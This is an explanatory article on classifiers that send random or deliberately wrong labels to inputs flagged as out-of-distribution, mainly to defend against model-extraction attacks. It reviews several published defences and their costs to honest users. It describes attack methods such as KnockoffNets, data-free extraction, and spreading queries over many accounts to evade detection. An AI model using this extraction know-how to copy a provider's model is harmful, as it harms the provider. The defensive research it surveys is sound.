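# Random Responses to Suspected Out-of-Distribution Inputs: Costs and Trade-offs

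## What does it mean to answer an out-of-distribution input at random?

A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed list of categories. Suppose a company sells online access to a classifier trained to name seventeen species of flower from photographs, and a customer uploads a photograph of a kitchen. The classifier has no category for kitchens. Its last step, a function called softmax, turns its internal scores for the seventeen species into probabilities that add up to one. Unless the developers have added a further check, the customer gets back the name of whichever species has the highest probability.

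Researchers have designed systems that check whether a photograph looks too unlike the training pictures. If it does, the system discards the model's answer and sends something else instead, such as a flower name picked at random, without telling the user that it is random. The main published reason is to stop outsiders from copying the model by sending it queries. But the check also catches some people who sent good photographs of flowers.

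The kitchen example resembles real experiments. In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) trained a network to 98.2% accuracy on a collection of seventeen flower species, using pictures of indoor scenes as out-of-distribution examples during training. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sent indoor scenes to a flower model to simulate a thief's queries.

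### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

An input is in-distribution if it resembles the model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Most models are built on the assumption that inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the training data, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption. It can fail because an input belongs to a new category, as with the kitchen (semantic shift), or because it shows a known category in an unfamiliar form, like a tulip in a watercolour (covariate shift).

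*COOkeD* (2025) counts only new categories as OOD, on the grounds that a classifier should handle a tulip in any style, while Yang and colleagues use the term for both new categories and new styles. Flagging the watercolour is therefore a mistake under the narrow definition but correct under the broad one. The customer who sent it gets a useless answer either way, so the broad definition is probably better for working out who is harmed.

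A detector is the component that decides. It computes a score for each input and compares the score with a threshold. The simplest score is the model's own highest probability:

$$s(x) = \max_k p_k(x), \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x) \le \tau$$

With seventeen flowers, $s(x)$ lies between 1/17 and 1. If a clear photo of a tulip scores 0.97, the kitchen photo scores 0.30 and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.6, the tulip passes and the system flags the kitchen. Other detectors measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training images. The detector in D-ADD scores a run of recent inputs from the same account together. Whichever kind of score a detector uses, there are four possible outcomes.

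| | Detector lets it pass | Detector flags it |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution input (a tulip) | Correct pass: the user gets the model's real answer | False positive: the user gets the substitute |
| OOD input (a kitchen) | False negative: the user gets the model's real answer | Correct flag: the user gets the substitute |

Raising $\tau$ flags more kitchens and more tulips. Kariyappa and Qureshi write the opposite, which looks like a slip, because in their own formula an input passes when its top probability exceeds the threshold. Yang and colleagues follow a common convention in this literature and treat normal inputs as the "positives", so their "false positive rate" is the share of OOD inputs that pass. Those inputs are the false negatives in the table above.

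Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that even a well-chosen threshold could not eliminate both errors, at least for detectors that depend on the classifier itself. A low top probability means that the model's output is split between labels, which doesn't necessarily mean that the input is out-of-distribution. An ordinary photograph containing two of the known categories will also split the probabilities. And a classifier for cats and dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane has the features that the classifier uses to tell the two animals apart.

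### What the service can send back

A service can express its answers in either of two formats. A hard label is a single category name: "tulip". A soft label is a probability for every category: 62% tulip, 21% crocus and so on down the list. The format affects how much a user can tell about a flagged input, for which the service has roughly five options:

- It can answer as usual, and the kitchen comes back as whichever flower scored highest. As a hard label this looks exactly like a good answer. A soft label with a low top probability gives the user a hint, though not a dependable one, given the airplane.
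- It can abstain, which means declining openly or passing the photograph to a person or another system. The user can recognise this in any format.
- It can return equal probabilities, about 5.9% for each of the seventeen flowers. Anyone who reads the soft label can see that it is empty. A service that sends only hard labels does not really have this option, because it would still have to pick one of seventeen tied names.
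- It can return a random label: a name drawn from the list, or an invented set of probabilities. D-ADD does this. Nothing in a single answer gives it away, and if the flagged photograph really was a flower, an even draw will be right about one time in seventeen.
- It can return a trained wrong label. Adaptive Misinformation, Kariyappa and Qureshi's system, keeps a second network for the purpose, which they trained on the same data with the objective reversed, so that it gives the correct category a low probability. Its answers have the form of ordinary answers.

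Some designs fall in between. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) describes a defence called EDM, which gets its randomness from a set of diverse models whose outputs differ on OOD inputs.

The customer who photographed a kitchen will not believe "tulip", because she knows what she photographed. Wrong labels, whether random or trained, mainly convince people who don't already know the answer, and those people have the best reason to use the service. A suspicious user could send the same photograph twice, since two independent draws from seventeen names agree only one time in seventeen. But the service can defeat that test by making the draw depend on the photograph, so that a repeat gets the same label. The user could also look at the confidence. Kariyappa and Qureshi consider an attacker who might do this to keep only the confident answers. Their remedy is to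 adjust the probabilities until real and false answers show the same spread of confidence, which would also take the clue away from honest users.

One reason to withhold a model's answer is that the model has no sound basis for it. If an image contains no flower, any flower name the model gives is a guess, and somebody might act on it. Yang and colleagues give the examples of a food classifier that should reject selfies and a self-driving car that should hand control back to the driver in a scene unlike anything in its training. This is a good argument for abstaining and a fair one for returning equal probabilities, but a very weak one for returning a disguised random label, which replaces one unsupported guess with another.

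The other motive is to withhold information from someone who is copying the model. Here it helps that the bad answers look like good ones. A copyist who could see which queries the service had refused would drop them and train on the rest, but one who can't identify the bad answers will train on them too.

### Copying a model through its interface

Model stealing, also called model extraction, means training a copy of a model on the answers that its public interface returns. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated it on commercial services, using models that they had trained in their own accounts to play the victims. For some kinds of model it is a matter of school algebra. A logistic regression with $d$ input features returns the probability

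$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

and taking $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ leaves $w \cdot x + \beta$, which is linear in the unknowns. There are $d+1$ of these ($d$ weights in $w$, plus $\beta$), so $d+1$ random queries are very likely to give enough equations to solve for all of them. On Amazon's service, Tramèr and colleagues extracted an exact equivalent of a model for handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. A thief might want to avoid the per-query charge, to learn about private training data, or to study a spam or fraud filter in order to get past it.

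Deep neural networks are harder to copy with this kind of equation-solving, so the attacker trains a new network to imitate the original. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's illustration, the target sorts dogs by breed and the attacker has only pictures of cats. He sends in the cat pictures, records which breed the service returns for each, and trains his own network on the results. The usual measure of success is clone accuracy, the copy's accuracy on the original task. Kariyappa and Qureshi cite attacks of this kind whose copies reached up to 0.99 times the accuracy of the original. Their own tests allowed the attacker 50,000 queries, which would cost $25 at the minimum price Google set for such queries in 2016, $0.50 per thousand. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists later attacks on language models, driving systems and financial risk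 models.

Model stealing is linked to OOD detection because the typical thief queries a dog classifier with other images, such as cats. As Mei and colleagues point out, a thief with plenty of suitable dog photographs could train a comparable model by other means, so the typical thief is short of them and has to send something else. Kariyappa and Qureshi go further and say that all existing attacks invariably produce OOD queries.

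A provider could return only hard labels, which carry less information per query than probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues found that this slows attackers but doesn't stop them, though they may need up to 100 times more queries. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018) object in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* that leaving out the probabilities also makes the service much less useful to honest customers. Their alternative distorts the probabilities enough to make them useless for copying, and it either cut the copy's accuracy by at least 20% or forced the attacker to send up to 64 times more queries. But methods that leave the top category unchanged still give the attacker a correct hard label for every query, which can be enough to copy the model. Mei and colleagues cite an attack that used only hard labels and still reached about 93% of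 the target's performance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs.

So a provider who wants stronger protection has to return some wrong labels on purpose. Doing that to every customer would ruin the service. The detector is supposed to prevent this by confining the wrong labels to attackers.

### Who receives the random answers

In practice, random answers go to a mix of users. Some are ordinary users whose inputs were flagged by mistake (false positives). They sent a photo of a flower, perhaps with another species in the frame, and its score fell on the wrong side of the threshold.

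Others are honest users whose inputs really are OOD. Li and colleagues mention medical images from a different hospital or machine, and speech in an accent that the training recordings lacked. Flagging these inputs is correct detection, so it doesn't count as an error, even though the user gets a random answer. Li and colleagues think flagging is the wrong aim for many such inputs, and that developers should instead want a model that can handle, for example, the other hospital's scans.

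Then there are the attackers, for whom the random answers were meant.

In Kariyappa and Qureshi's design, anyone who sends an OOD input "is considered to be malicious". There is good reason to doubt this working assumption, because a detector measures how closely an input resembles the training data, which doesn't reveal the sender's intent. In the older field of novelty detection, according to Yang and colleagues, researchers usually treat unfamiliar inputs as material to learn from, without suspecting fraud. Mei and colleagues warn that some legitimate queries are further from the training data than attack queries are. They assume only that honest users' inputs are closer to the training data overall, and they call it overly idealised to test a defence with honest users whose inputs all match the training data. In one of their harder tests, the target model is built for handwritten digits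 from one collection, and the honest users send digits from another, sometimes only three of the ten.

The inference also fails in the other direction. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), an attacker who knows what the model is for and has enough unlabelled data from the same distribution as the training set is "virtually undetectable". This is compatible with the argument that a thief with good data has no need to steal, provided that "good data" includes labels. Someone can own many photographs of dogs without knowing the breeds, and the service sells those labels.

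### Warner's randomised response

Statisticians have used the phrase "randomised response" since 1965 for something else. Warner, in *Randomized Response*, wanted honest survey data on questions that people prefer to dodge. Suppose everyone belongs to Group A or Group B, and membership is embarrassing. The interviewer hands over a spinner that points to A with probability $p$ and to B with probability $1-p$. The respondent spins it out of sight and answers only "yes" or "no", according to whether it points to his own group. Nobody can work out his group from a "yes". If the true share of Group A is $\pi$, though, the chance of a "yes" is

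$$P(\text{yes}) = \pi p + (1-\pi)(1-p)$$

and since the analyst knows $p$, she can solve for $\pi$. With $p = 0.75$ and 45% of people answering "yes", the estimate is 40%. The cost is precision. Warner works out that, for an evenly divided population and $p = 0.75$, about 400 interviews give the accuracy that 100 truthful direct answers would give. At $p = 1/2$ the answers carry no information at all. In a later variant, which *More is not always better* describes, a coin flip determines whether the respondent answers truthfully or just says "yes"; the same paper doubts that all respondents understand the procedure or trust it.

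Randomness protects the party who answers in both settings. In Warner's method, though, the respondent and interviewer both know that chance is involved, the rate is the same for everyone, and the analyst uses that rate to estimate the figure she wants. A service that sends random labels to flagged users doesn't tell them that it does so or how often, and its purpose is to let anyone copying the model recover as little as possible.

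## How have such systems been built, and what did their tests show?

Most later systems of this kind either build on Adaptive Misinformation or are designed to outperform it. Kariyappa and Qureshi based its design on one measurement. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories such as cats and trucks, and recorded the highest probability it gave to any category for each of three sorts of query. Held-out CIFAR-10 photographs represented an honest customer's queries. One simulated thief sent photographs from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and another sent synthetic pictures made by repeatedly altering a few genuine ones. The honest queries mostly got high values, while the queries from both thieves clustered lower. A threshold on this probability should therefore separate many of the honest queries from many of the thieves' queries.

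### Adaptive Misinformation

The separation improves if the classifier has learned to be unsure about strange pictures. Kariyappa and Qureshi get this from outlier exposure, a technique that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich published in 2018. During training the network sees labelled flowers together with a set of unrelated pictures, and it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[L(f(x'),U)\big]$$

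$L$ is a loss that shrinks as the network's probabilities approach their target. For a flower $x$, the target is the right species $y$. For an unrelated picture $x'$, the target $U$ is an equal probability for every category, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this part of the loss. With cross-entropy loss and seventeen flower categories, a picture of a kitchen adds $2.83\lambda$ to the loss if the network spreads its probability evenly. It adds $4.78\lambda$ if the network puts 90% on "tulip" and splits the rest evenly among the other sixteen. Training therefore pushes the network towards the even spread, which lowers its top probability for the kitchen.

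The flower model used indoor scenes as its training examples of strange pictures, but the thief in the main test sent pictures from ImageNet, a large general collection. This makes the test more convincing, because the detector had to recognise kinds of strange pictures it had not trained on.

The second network, $\hat f$, which answers the flagged inputs, minimises $L(1-\hat f(x),\,y)$ on the same flowers. For a tulip this comes to

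$$-\log\big(1-\hat f_{\text{tulip}}(x)\big)$$

which is 2.30 if $\hat f$ gives "tulip" 90% and only 0.01 if it gives "tulip" 1%. It makes no difference to the loss which wrong species gets the remaining probability.

Because $\hat f$ trains only on flowers, flowers are the inputs on which it is reliably wrong, and a flower mostly reaches it when the detector has made a mistake. If an honest customer's oddly lit tulip fell below the threshold, the customer would do better with a name drawn at random, which would have a one in seventeen chance of being right.

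The service then returns a weighted average of the two networks' probabilities:

$$y'=(1-\alpha)\,f(x)+\alpha\,\hat f(x),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)}}$$

Here $y_{\max}$ is the highest probability in $f(x)$, $\tau$ is the threshold and $\nu$ controls how steeply the weight changes. Kariyappa and Qureshi set $\nu$ to 1000. To illustrate the effect, suppose that $\tau = 0.6$ and that, for two nearly identical photographs of tulips, $f$ gives "crocus" 0.20, while $\hat f$ gives "crocus" 0.90 and "tulip" 0.01.

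| | Photograph just above $\tau$ | Photograph just below $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| $y_{\max}$ (for "tulip") | 0.605 | 0.595 |
| Weight $\alpha$ on the wrong answer | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| Returned probability of "tulip" | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Returned probability of "crocus" | 0.20 | 0.90 |

A difference of one percentage point turned a hesitant correct answer into a confident wrong one. The formula is smooth, but $\alpha$ falls from 0.99 to 0.01 as $y_{\max}$ changes by about one percentage point, so in practice it acts as a switch. Raising $\tau$ to 0.7 would put the first photograph on the wrong side as well.

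### What the flower result cost

The main test used KnockoffNets, the same kind of attack as using cat pictures to steal the dog classifier. Kariyappa and Qureshi gave the attacker a lot of help by letting him know the target's architecture and, for the flower model, start from a network already trained on ImageNet.

They compared their system with Prediction Poisoning, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz published in 2019. Prediction Poisoning has no detector and mixes wrong probabilities into the answer to every query. These are chosen so that a copy trained on the answers will adjust its weights in a direction far from the right one. The provider can control only how heavily the wrong probabilities are mixed in.

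On the Flowers-17 image dataset, the copy reached 63.6% accuracy under Prediction Poisoning and 14.3% under Adaptive Misinformation, while random guessing would score about 5.9%. The comparison is fair because the service itself classified about 91.1% of ordinary flower photographs correctly in both cases.

But an undefended service got 98.2% right. The defence therefore raised the number of misidentified flowers from 1.8 in a hundred to 8.9, nearly five times as many. In their abstract, Kariyappa and Qureshi report a much smaller loss for honest users, of less than 0.5%, while the copy loses up to 40% of its accuracy. These results are consistent because each threshold setting gives a different pair of accuracies and the tests covered four datasets. But Kariyappa and Qureshi did not report the 14.3% and the loss of less than 0.5% as a single result.

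As Kariyappa and Qureshi strengthened the mixture in Prediction Poisoning, the service's own accuracy dropped to zero, yet copies of the flower model and the handwritten-digit model were still close to 50% accurate. Probabilities that rank the wrong category first can still track the true prediction further down the list. On the digits, with both services at about 92% accuracy, they found that the answers from Adaptive Misinformation were further from the true predictions than those from Prediction Poisoning. This is a decent argument for discarding a flagged answer altogether instead of distorting it.

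Adaptive Misinformation had less of an advantage against attackers who altered genuine pictures. When these attackers used only the top category of each answer, Adaptive Misinformation did about as well as Prediction Poisoning or slightly better.

All the accuracy figures for the service come from ordinary test photographs. None of the tests simulates a legitimate customer whose inputs really are OOD.

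### The ensemble, and a less flattering retest

In 2021 Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi followed with the Ensemble of Diverse Models (EDM), described in the previous section. According to *Isolation and Induction* (2023), EDM's models are trained to disagree on OOD inputs. All of them should label a clear tulip a tulip, but one might label a kitchen a crocus and another a daffodil. The thief then has no consistent behaviour to imitate. Like Adaptive Misinformation, EDM needs OOD examples for training, but it doesn't need a network trained to be wrong.

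In *Model-Guardian*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both defences against seven "data-free" attacks, in which the thief has no photographs. Instead, he trains a second network, called a generator, to produce pictures worth sending, and improves it as the answers come in. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 model, one of these attacks, DFME, produced a copy with 88.1% accuracy. The copy reached 82.0% under Adaptive Misinformation and 83.7% under the ensemble. Across all seven attacks on that model, Adaptive Misinformation lowered the copy's accuracy by between 2.6 and 7.3 points. It also lowered accuracy for honest users by 0.9 points. Prediction Poisoning did better than either defence, holding the DFME copy to 70.5% and lowering accuracy for honest users by 0.4 points, which reverses the order that Kariyappa and Qureshi found.

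Yang, Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival system, so they had little reason to tune the older ones well. The reversal also has plausible technical explanations. Their attacker could send 20 million queries, 400 times as many as in the original tests, and Kariyappa and Qureshi had conceded that enough queries would overcome their defence. The defence was probably set to a milder level too, given how little accuracy honest users lost. A generator can also adapt its pictures to the defence. Mei and colleagues mention an attack that searches for pictures the target model classifies with high confidence, and a detector based on the highest probability lets those pictures through.

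*Model-Guardian* itself has a different kind of detector, which looks for traces that image generators leave behind. The response to a flagged query is also different. The service adds the same amount $r$ to every probability and rescales:

$$p_i''=\frac{p_i+r}{1+Kr}$$

where $K$ is the number of categories. With seventeen flowers and $r = 0.5$, a tulip at 97% comes back at about 15%, and a flower that had no probability at all comes back at about 5%. The order never changes. An honest customer flagged by mistake still reads "tulip" at the top of the list, which is much kinder than a random label. The thief can read it too, of course. When the service sent these flattened answers to everyone and used no detector, the copy still reached 53.5% under DFME.

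The system also closes accounts, and most of its protection came from openly refusing service in this way. After 50,000 queries, the service cuts off anyone with more than half of their queries flagged. Detection and cut-off alone held the copy to 15.2%, and adding the flattening lowered this only to 11.8%. Yang, Chen and colleagues admit that several accounts working together could get around the cut-off. With a budget of 20 million queries, 400 accounts would be enough, each used until the service closes it.

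### How D-ADD works

D-ADD comes closest to the plain idea of a random response, and nearly all the ingenuity in it goes into the detector. For each photograph that arrives, the service does the following:

1. It runs the photograph through the classifier. The earlier layers produce a list of numbers that describe the picture, its features, and the last layer turns these into the normal prediction.
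2. It shifts the features towards the average for the predicted category, strongly if the prediction is confident and hardly at all if it is split. This is meant to excuse honest photographs that differ only in background or resolution.
3. It adds the shifted features and the prediction to a window that holds the latest 16 or 32 queries from the same account. A new account starts with a window full of training pictures, so that its first queries don't raise an alarm.
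4. It sorts the window by predicted category and measures, within each category, how far the account's pictures lie from the training pictures.
5. It averages these distances, weighting each category by its share of the window. If the result exceeds the threshold, the customer gets a random label, and otherwise the real prediction.

The distance in step 4 compares both the average and the spread of the features:

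$$d_c=\|\mu_c^r-\mu_c^a\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left[\Sigma_c^r+\Sigma_c^a-2(\Sigma_c^r\Sigma_c^a)^{1/2}\right]$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix, $r$ the reference (training) pictures of category $c$ and $a$ the account's. With a single feature this simplifies to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

Suppose that training tulips have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on that feature, and training crocuses 20 and 3. A thief's window holds 32 indoor scenes. The model has called 20 of them tulips, with mean 4 and standard deviation 5, which gives a distance of 36 + 9 = 45. It has called the other 12 crocuses, with mean 12 and standard deviation 4, for a distance of 64 + 1 = 65. The account's score is

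$$\tfrac{20}{32}\times 45+\tfrac{12}{32}\times 65=52.5$$

A gardener who sends only tulips, with mean 9.5 and standard deviation 2.2, scores about 0.3. Comparing within categories protects her, because a detector that pooled all the features would treat the absence of the other sixteen species as suspicious. Mei and colleagues confirmed that a pooled version of their detector did badly when honest users sent only a few categories.

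A window works better than a single query because one odd photograph is weak evidence about a customer, and the average of sixteen independent photographs varies only a quarter as much as a single one. The drawback is that a photograph's treatment depends on the others in the window. If the gardener uploads thirty watercolours and then a normal tulip, the tulip may get a random label because the window is still full of watercolours. A new thief may also get a few real answers before his pictures have replaced the training pictures in the window.

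D-ADD needs little time and memory to run. Mei and colleagues measured a delay of less than 5 milliseconds per query, and a window of 64 pictures, with 256 features per picture, takes up 64 kilobytes. Unlike Adaptive Misinformation and the ensemble, D-ADD doesn't require retraining the model or collecting OOD examples.

### What D-ADD achieved

The table gives clone accuracies that Mei and colleagues report for KnockoffNets when the service returns full probabilities. All figures are percentages.

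| Target model | Copy, no defence | Copy, Adaptive Misinformation | Copy, ensemble | Copy, D-ADD | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.23 | 83.5 | 51.34 | 10.18 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.11 | 77.2 | 68.50 | 12.42 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.31 | 51.0 | 41.16 | 3.15 | 1 |
| Flowers-17 | 82.35 | 27.2 | 30.15 | 6.88 | 5.9 |

Under D-ADD, the copies are barely better than guessing, even when the attacker relies on hard labels. One such attack produced a copy that scored 89.0% when the CIFAR-10 model was undefended, but only 10.2% under D-ADD. This is what one would expect if the detector caught nearly every attack query, since a copy trained on random labels has nothing to learn from.

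The columns for the older defences are less trustworthy. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figures as Mei and colleagues for the ensemble on the digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, to the second decimal, although the two papers report different accuracies for undefended copies. Both teams most likely took the ensemble figures from an earlier publication, which would make them a single measurement, possibly made on other target models. It's also unclear why the CIFAR-100 copy would be more accurate with Adaptive Misinformation (51.0%) than with no defence (49.3%), unless the two figures come from different set-ups. However, the gap between D-ADD and the other defences is so large that these problems probably don't change the ranking.

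Mei and colleagues write that the service loses less than 0.1% of its accuracy in the worst case, but their own figures show larger losses for two of the five models. The digit model falls from 99.25% to 98.97%, a loss of 0.28 points, and the CIFAR-100 model falls from 74.53% to 74.16%, a loss of 0.37 points. (They print the second loss as 0.50, apparently as a percentage of the original accuracy.) The other three models lose nothing. Both losses are small, but they are well above the 0.01% that Mei and colleagues aimed for when they set the threshold.

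### Honest users whose photographs differ

Unlike Kariyappa and Qureshi, Mei and colleagues tested their detector on honest users whose photographs differ from the training data. For the CIFAR-10 model, these users send pictures from STL-10, a collection of different photographs in nearly the same categories. Removing the monkeys, which CIFAR-10 lacks, leaves nine categories, so the set is called STL-9. The thief sends CIFAR-100 pictures as before.

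Mei and colleagues follow convention and call honest queries "positives". In the previous section's terms, their table gives the false negative rate at a false positive rate of 5%, with the threshold set to let 95% of honest queries pass.

| Honest users of the CIFAR-10 model | Attack queries that pass a highest-probability detector | Attack queries that pass D-ADD's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Send ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | 34.46% | 0.03% |
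| Send STL-9 pictures | 57.80% | 5.69% |

To serve 95% of the STL-9 queries properly, a provider using the simple detector has to let through more than half of the thief's queries, while one using D-ADD's detector lets through about one in eighteen. With D-ADD's detector, the share let through was 3.03% when honest users sent only three of the categories, and 1.99% when customers of the digit model sent digits from another collection. This is good evidence that scoring an account's recent queries together separates honest but unusual users from thieves much better than scoring each query alone.

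However, the test shows only that a suitable threshold exists for these users, and a real provider would have to find it without knowing who they are. In the defence itself, Mei and colleagues set the threshold by the accuracy lost on ordinary data. STL-9 photographs lie further from that data and tend to score higher, so at that setting the detector could flag 5% of them, or 50%. Mei and colleagues do not report the share, nor how accurate the defended service is for honest users who send shifted inputs, whether STL-9 pictures or unfamiliar digits. Every accuracy figure they give for the service comes from the ordinary test sets, so their claim of "little interference" for honest users is supported only for those who send ordinary inputs, who are the least likely to be affected.

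### Thieves who mix or spread their queries

A thief who knows about the window can try to dilute it with genuine pictures. In their adaptive test, Mei and colleagues gave the thief some of these to spread evenly among the unrelated ones. They call D-ADD robust if the resulting copy is worse than one trained on the genuine pictures alone, because the thief would then have no reason to use the unrelated ones.

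D-ADD passed in every case. With 500 genuine CIFAR-10 pictures among about 50,000 unrelated ones, the mixed copy reached 11.0% under D-ADD, compared with 87.4% with no defence. With 5,000 genuine pictures, it reached 27.5%, compared with 89.4%.

For comparison, a copy trained only on the 5,000 genuine pictures reached 70.5%, and one trained on only 600 pictures of digits reached 91.9%. A thief who has such pictures and lacks only the labels can send just those, and D-ADD should answer nearly all his queries correctly. Passing the test therefore means that adding unrelated pictures is pointless, not that the model is safe from someone with a few thousand suitable ones.

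The thief can also spread the queries over many accounts. Mei and colleagues admit this weakness, but argue that he would need thousands of accounts, because each can send only a few queries before the detector flags its window. That seems about right for their own experiments, since an attack with 50,000 queries would take 6,250 accounts if each could send eight before the first random label. A smaller window would force the thief to use more accounts, but it would also make the detector less reliable.

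According to Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Anthropic reported in 2026 that someone had tried to copy its language models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Khilar simulated campaigns of 50 accounts in real chat traffic, with each account sending about as many queries as an ordinary user. Monitors that checked one account at a time detected the campaigns in at most 1% of weeks. Chat is very different from flower photographs, and Khilar did not test D-ADD, but the result is consistent with the limitation that Mei and colleagues describe.

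The usual test of an account-based detector does not reveal this problem. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) states the assumption behind two earlier detectors: honest accounts contain only legitimate queries, and an attacker's account contains the whole attack. Some newer designs do not use account histories. One is *FlowGuard* (2026), a detector for systems that monitor energy networks for intruders. It was designed this way because account-based methods must collect enough queries from each identity before they can detect anything. Providers face a difficult choice, because D-ADD's advantage over single-query detectors comes from account histories.

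### Thieves whose queries are not OOD

Cheng and colleagues dispute the premise, shared by all these detectors, that a thief's queries look different from other users' queries. They argue that large models now train on vast amounts of varied public data, and that a thief may own a similarly broad collection that suits the task. A detector would then be unable to distinguish the thief's queries from anyone else's.

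Their own system, MISLEADER, has no detector and treats all customers alike. It replaces the original model $f_t$ with a defensive model $d$, trained against a simulated thief:

$$\min_{d}\ \max_{f_s}\ \Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,L\big(f_t(x),d(x)\big)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tilde P}\,L\big(f_s(x),d(x)\big)\Big]$$

The thief's copy, $f_s$, is trained to match $d$ on $\tilde P$, a set of training pictures that Cheng and colleagues cropped, flipped, distorted and recoloured to stand in for the thief's queries. Meanwhile, $d$ is trained to stay close to the original model on the unaltered pictures $P$ and to be hard to match on the altered ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two goals. The service trains three such models with different architectures and returns the average of their probabilities.

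Honest users lose no accuracy with this defence, at least on ordinary test pictures. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rises from 94.9% to 95.5%, probably because three models together make fewer mistakes than one. The protection varies a great deal with the attack. For each defence setting in the table below, the copy of the CIFAR-10 model that does best has the same architecture as one of the three defensive models.

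| Attack on the CIFAR-10 model | Copy, no defence | Copy, MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|
| Data-free, full probabilities (DFME) | 87.36% | 40.70% |
| Data-free, hard labels | 84.67% | 71.04% |
| KnockoffNets | 85.39% | 54.85% |

A thief who sees only category names still copies most of the model's ability. MISLEADER shares this weakness with the defences that leave the top category unchanged. A defence that treats all queries alike can spoil the probabilities, but it can't withhold correct names from thieves without also withholding them from honest customers.

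The experiments also don't test the objection very directly. In the data-free attacks, the thief sends artificial pictures rather than the well-chosen real photographs that worry Cheng and colleagues. KnockoffNets comes closer, since Cheng and colleagues describe its queries as similar to the training data, but they don't name the dataset the queries came from. Their case against the OOD assumption therefore rests mainly on their argument, which is a good one, rather than on their results.

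D-ADD relies on a weaker assumption, that honest queries are closer to the training data overall. This partly solves the problem, because an account's window of queries can reveal a difference that no single picture would. It works against a thief whose pictures are roughly suitable, but not against one whose pictures are as close to the training data as the customers' are. The 70.5% copy made from 5,000 genuine pictures suggests how well such a thief might do.

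*DiMEx* (2026) describes an attack that uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to search for useful queries, so it sends realistic pictures instead of the noise that earlier generators start with. The paper's claim that this makes traditional OOD-based defences ineffective seems too broad. A realistic picture of a kitchen is still OOD for a flower classifier, and Yang, Chen and colleagues report detecting 97% of batches of pictures from several diffusion models, the type of generator that includes Stable Diffusion. But an attacker could presumably generate realistic pictures of flowers instead.

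Wen, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, keep the original premise that attack queries are likely to be OOD. Their system protects models that classify graphs, meaning networks of linked items such as accounts and the payments between them. It compares the structure of each incoming graph with patterns learned from legitimate ones. The less the graph matches, the more the system distorts the model's internal calculations to make the output uninformative. They report that copies were up to 17% less accurate than under the best earlier defences. However, they require only that the attacker's graphs are not exact duplicates of the provider's, and allow the two to share features. An attacker's graphs could therefore closely resemble legitimate ones, leaving little structural difference for the system to detect.

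## How do the detector's mistakes change accuracy?

In these tests, defences that returned wrong labels lowered accuracy for honest users by between zero and about seven percentage points. Most of that loss comes from false positives, and its size depends on the share $f$ of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags, the accuracy $a$ that the model would have had on those inputs, and the number of categories $K$.

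Let $b$ be the model's accuracy on the in-distribution inputs that pass. Without a detector, the service's accuracy on in-distribution inputs is $(1-f)b+fa$. With one, the inputs that pass still get the model's answers, while each flagged input gets a label drawn evenly from $K$ names, which is right one time in $K$. The accuracy becomes $(1-f)b+f/K$, and the difference is

$$\text{loss}=f\left(a-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

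A random guess among ten categories is right 10% of the time on average. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of in-distribution inputs, and the model would have got 70% of those right, accuracy on in-distribution inputs falls by 0.05 × (0.70 − 0.10), or 3.0 percentage points. If the model would have got 94% of them right, accuracy falls by 4.2 points.

Other substitutes change only the last term. A trained wrong label is almost never right, so the $1/K$ disappears and the accuracy losses become 3.5 and 4.7 points. Flattening the probabilities while keeping the top category in place does not reduce accuracy.

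The loss can't exceed $f$, because $a$ can't exceed 100%, so a published loss gives a minimum for $f$. The accuracy of Kariyappa and Qureshi's flower service fell from 98.2% to 91.1%, so if the detector alone caused the fall, it must have flagged at least 7.1% of ordinary flower photographs. If $a$ was 70%, it flagged about 10%.

### Flagged inputs are usually the hard ones

A detector that uses the model's highest probability flags the inputs for which that probability is lowest, which are also the inputs the model most often gets wrong. Researchers use this score to detect both out-of-distribution inputs and misclassifications. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that Hendrycks and Gimpel used it in 2017 to separate a classifier's correct answers from its incorrect ones, with fairly good results.

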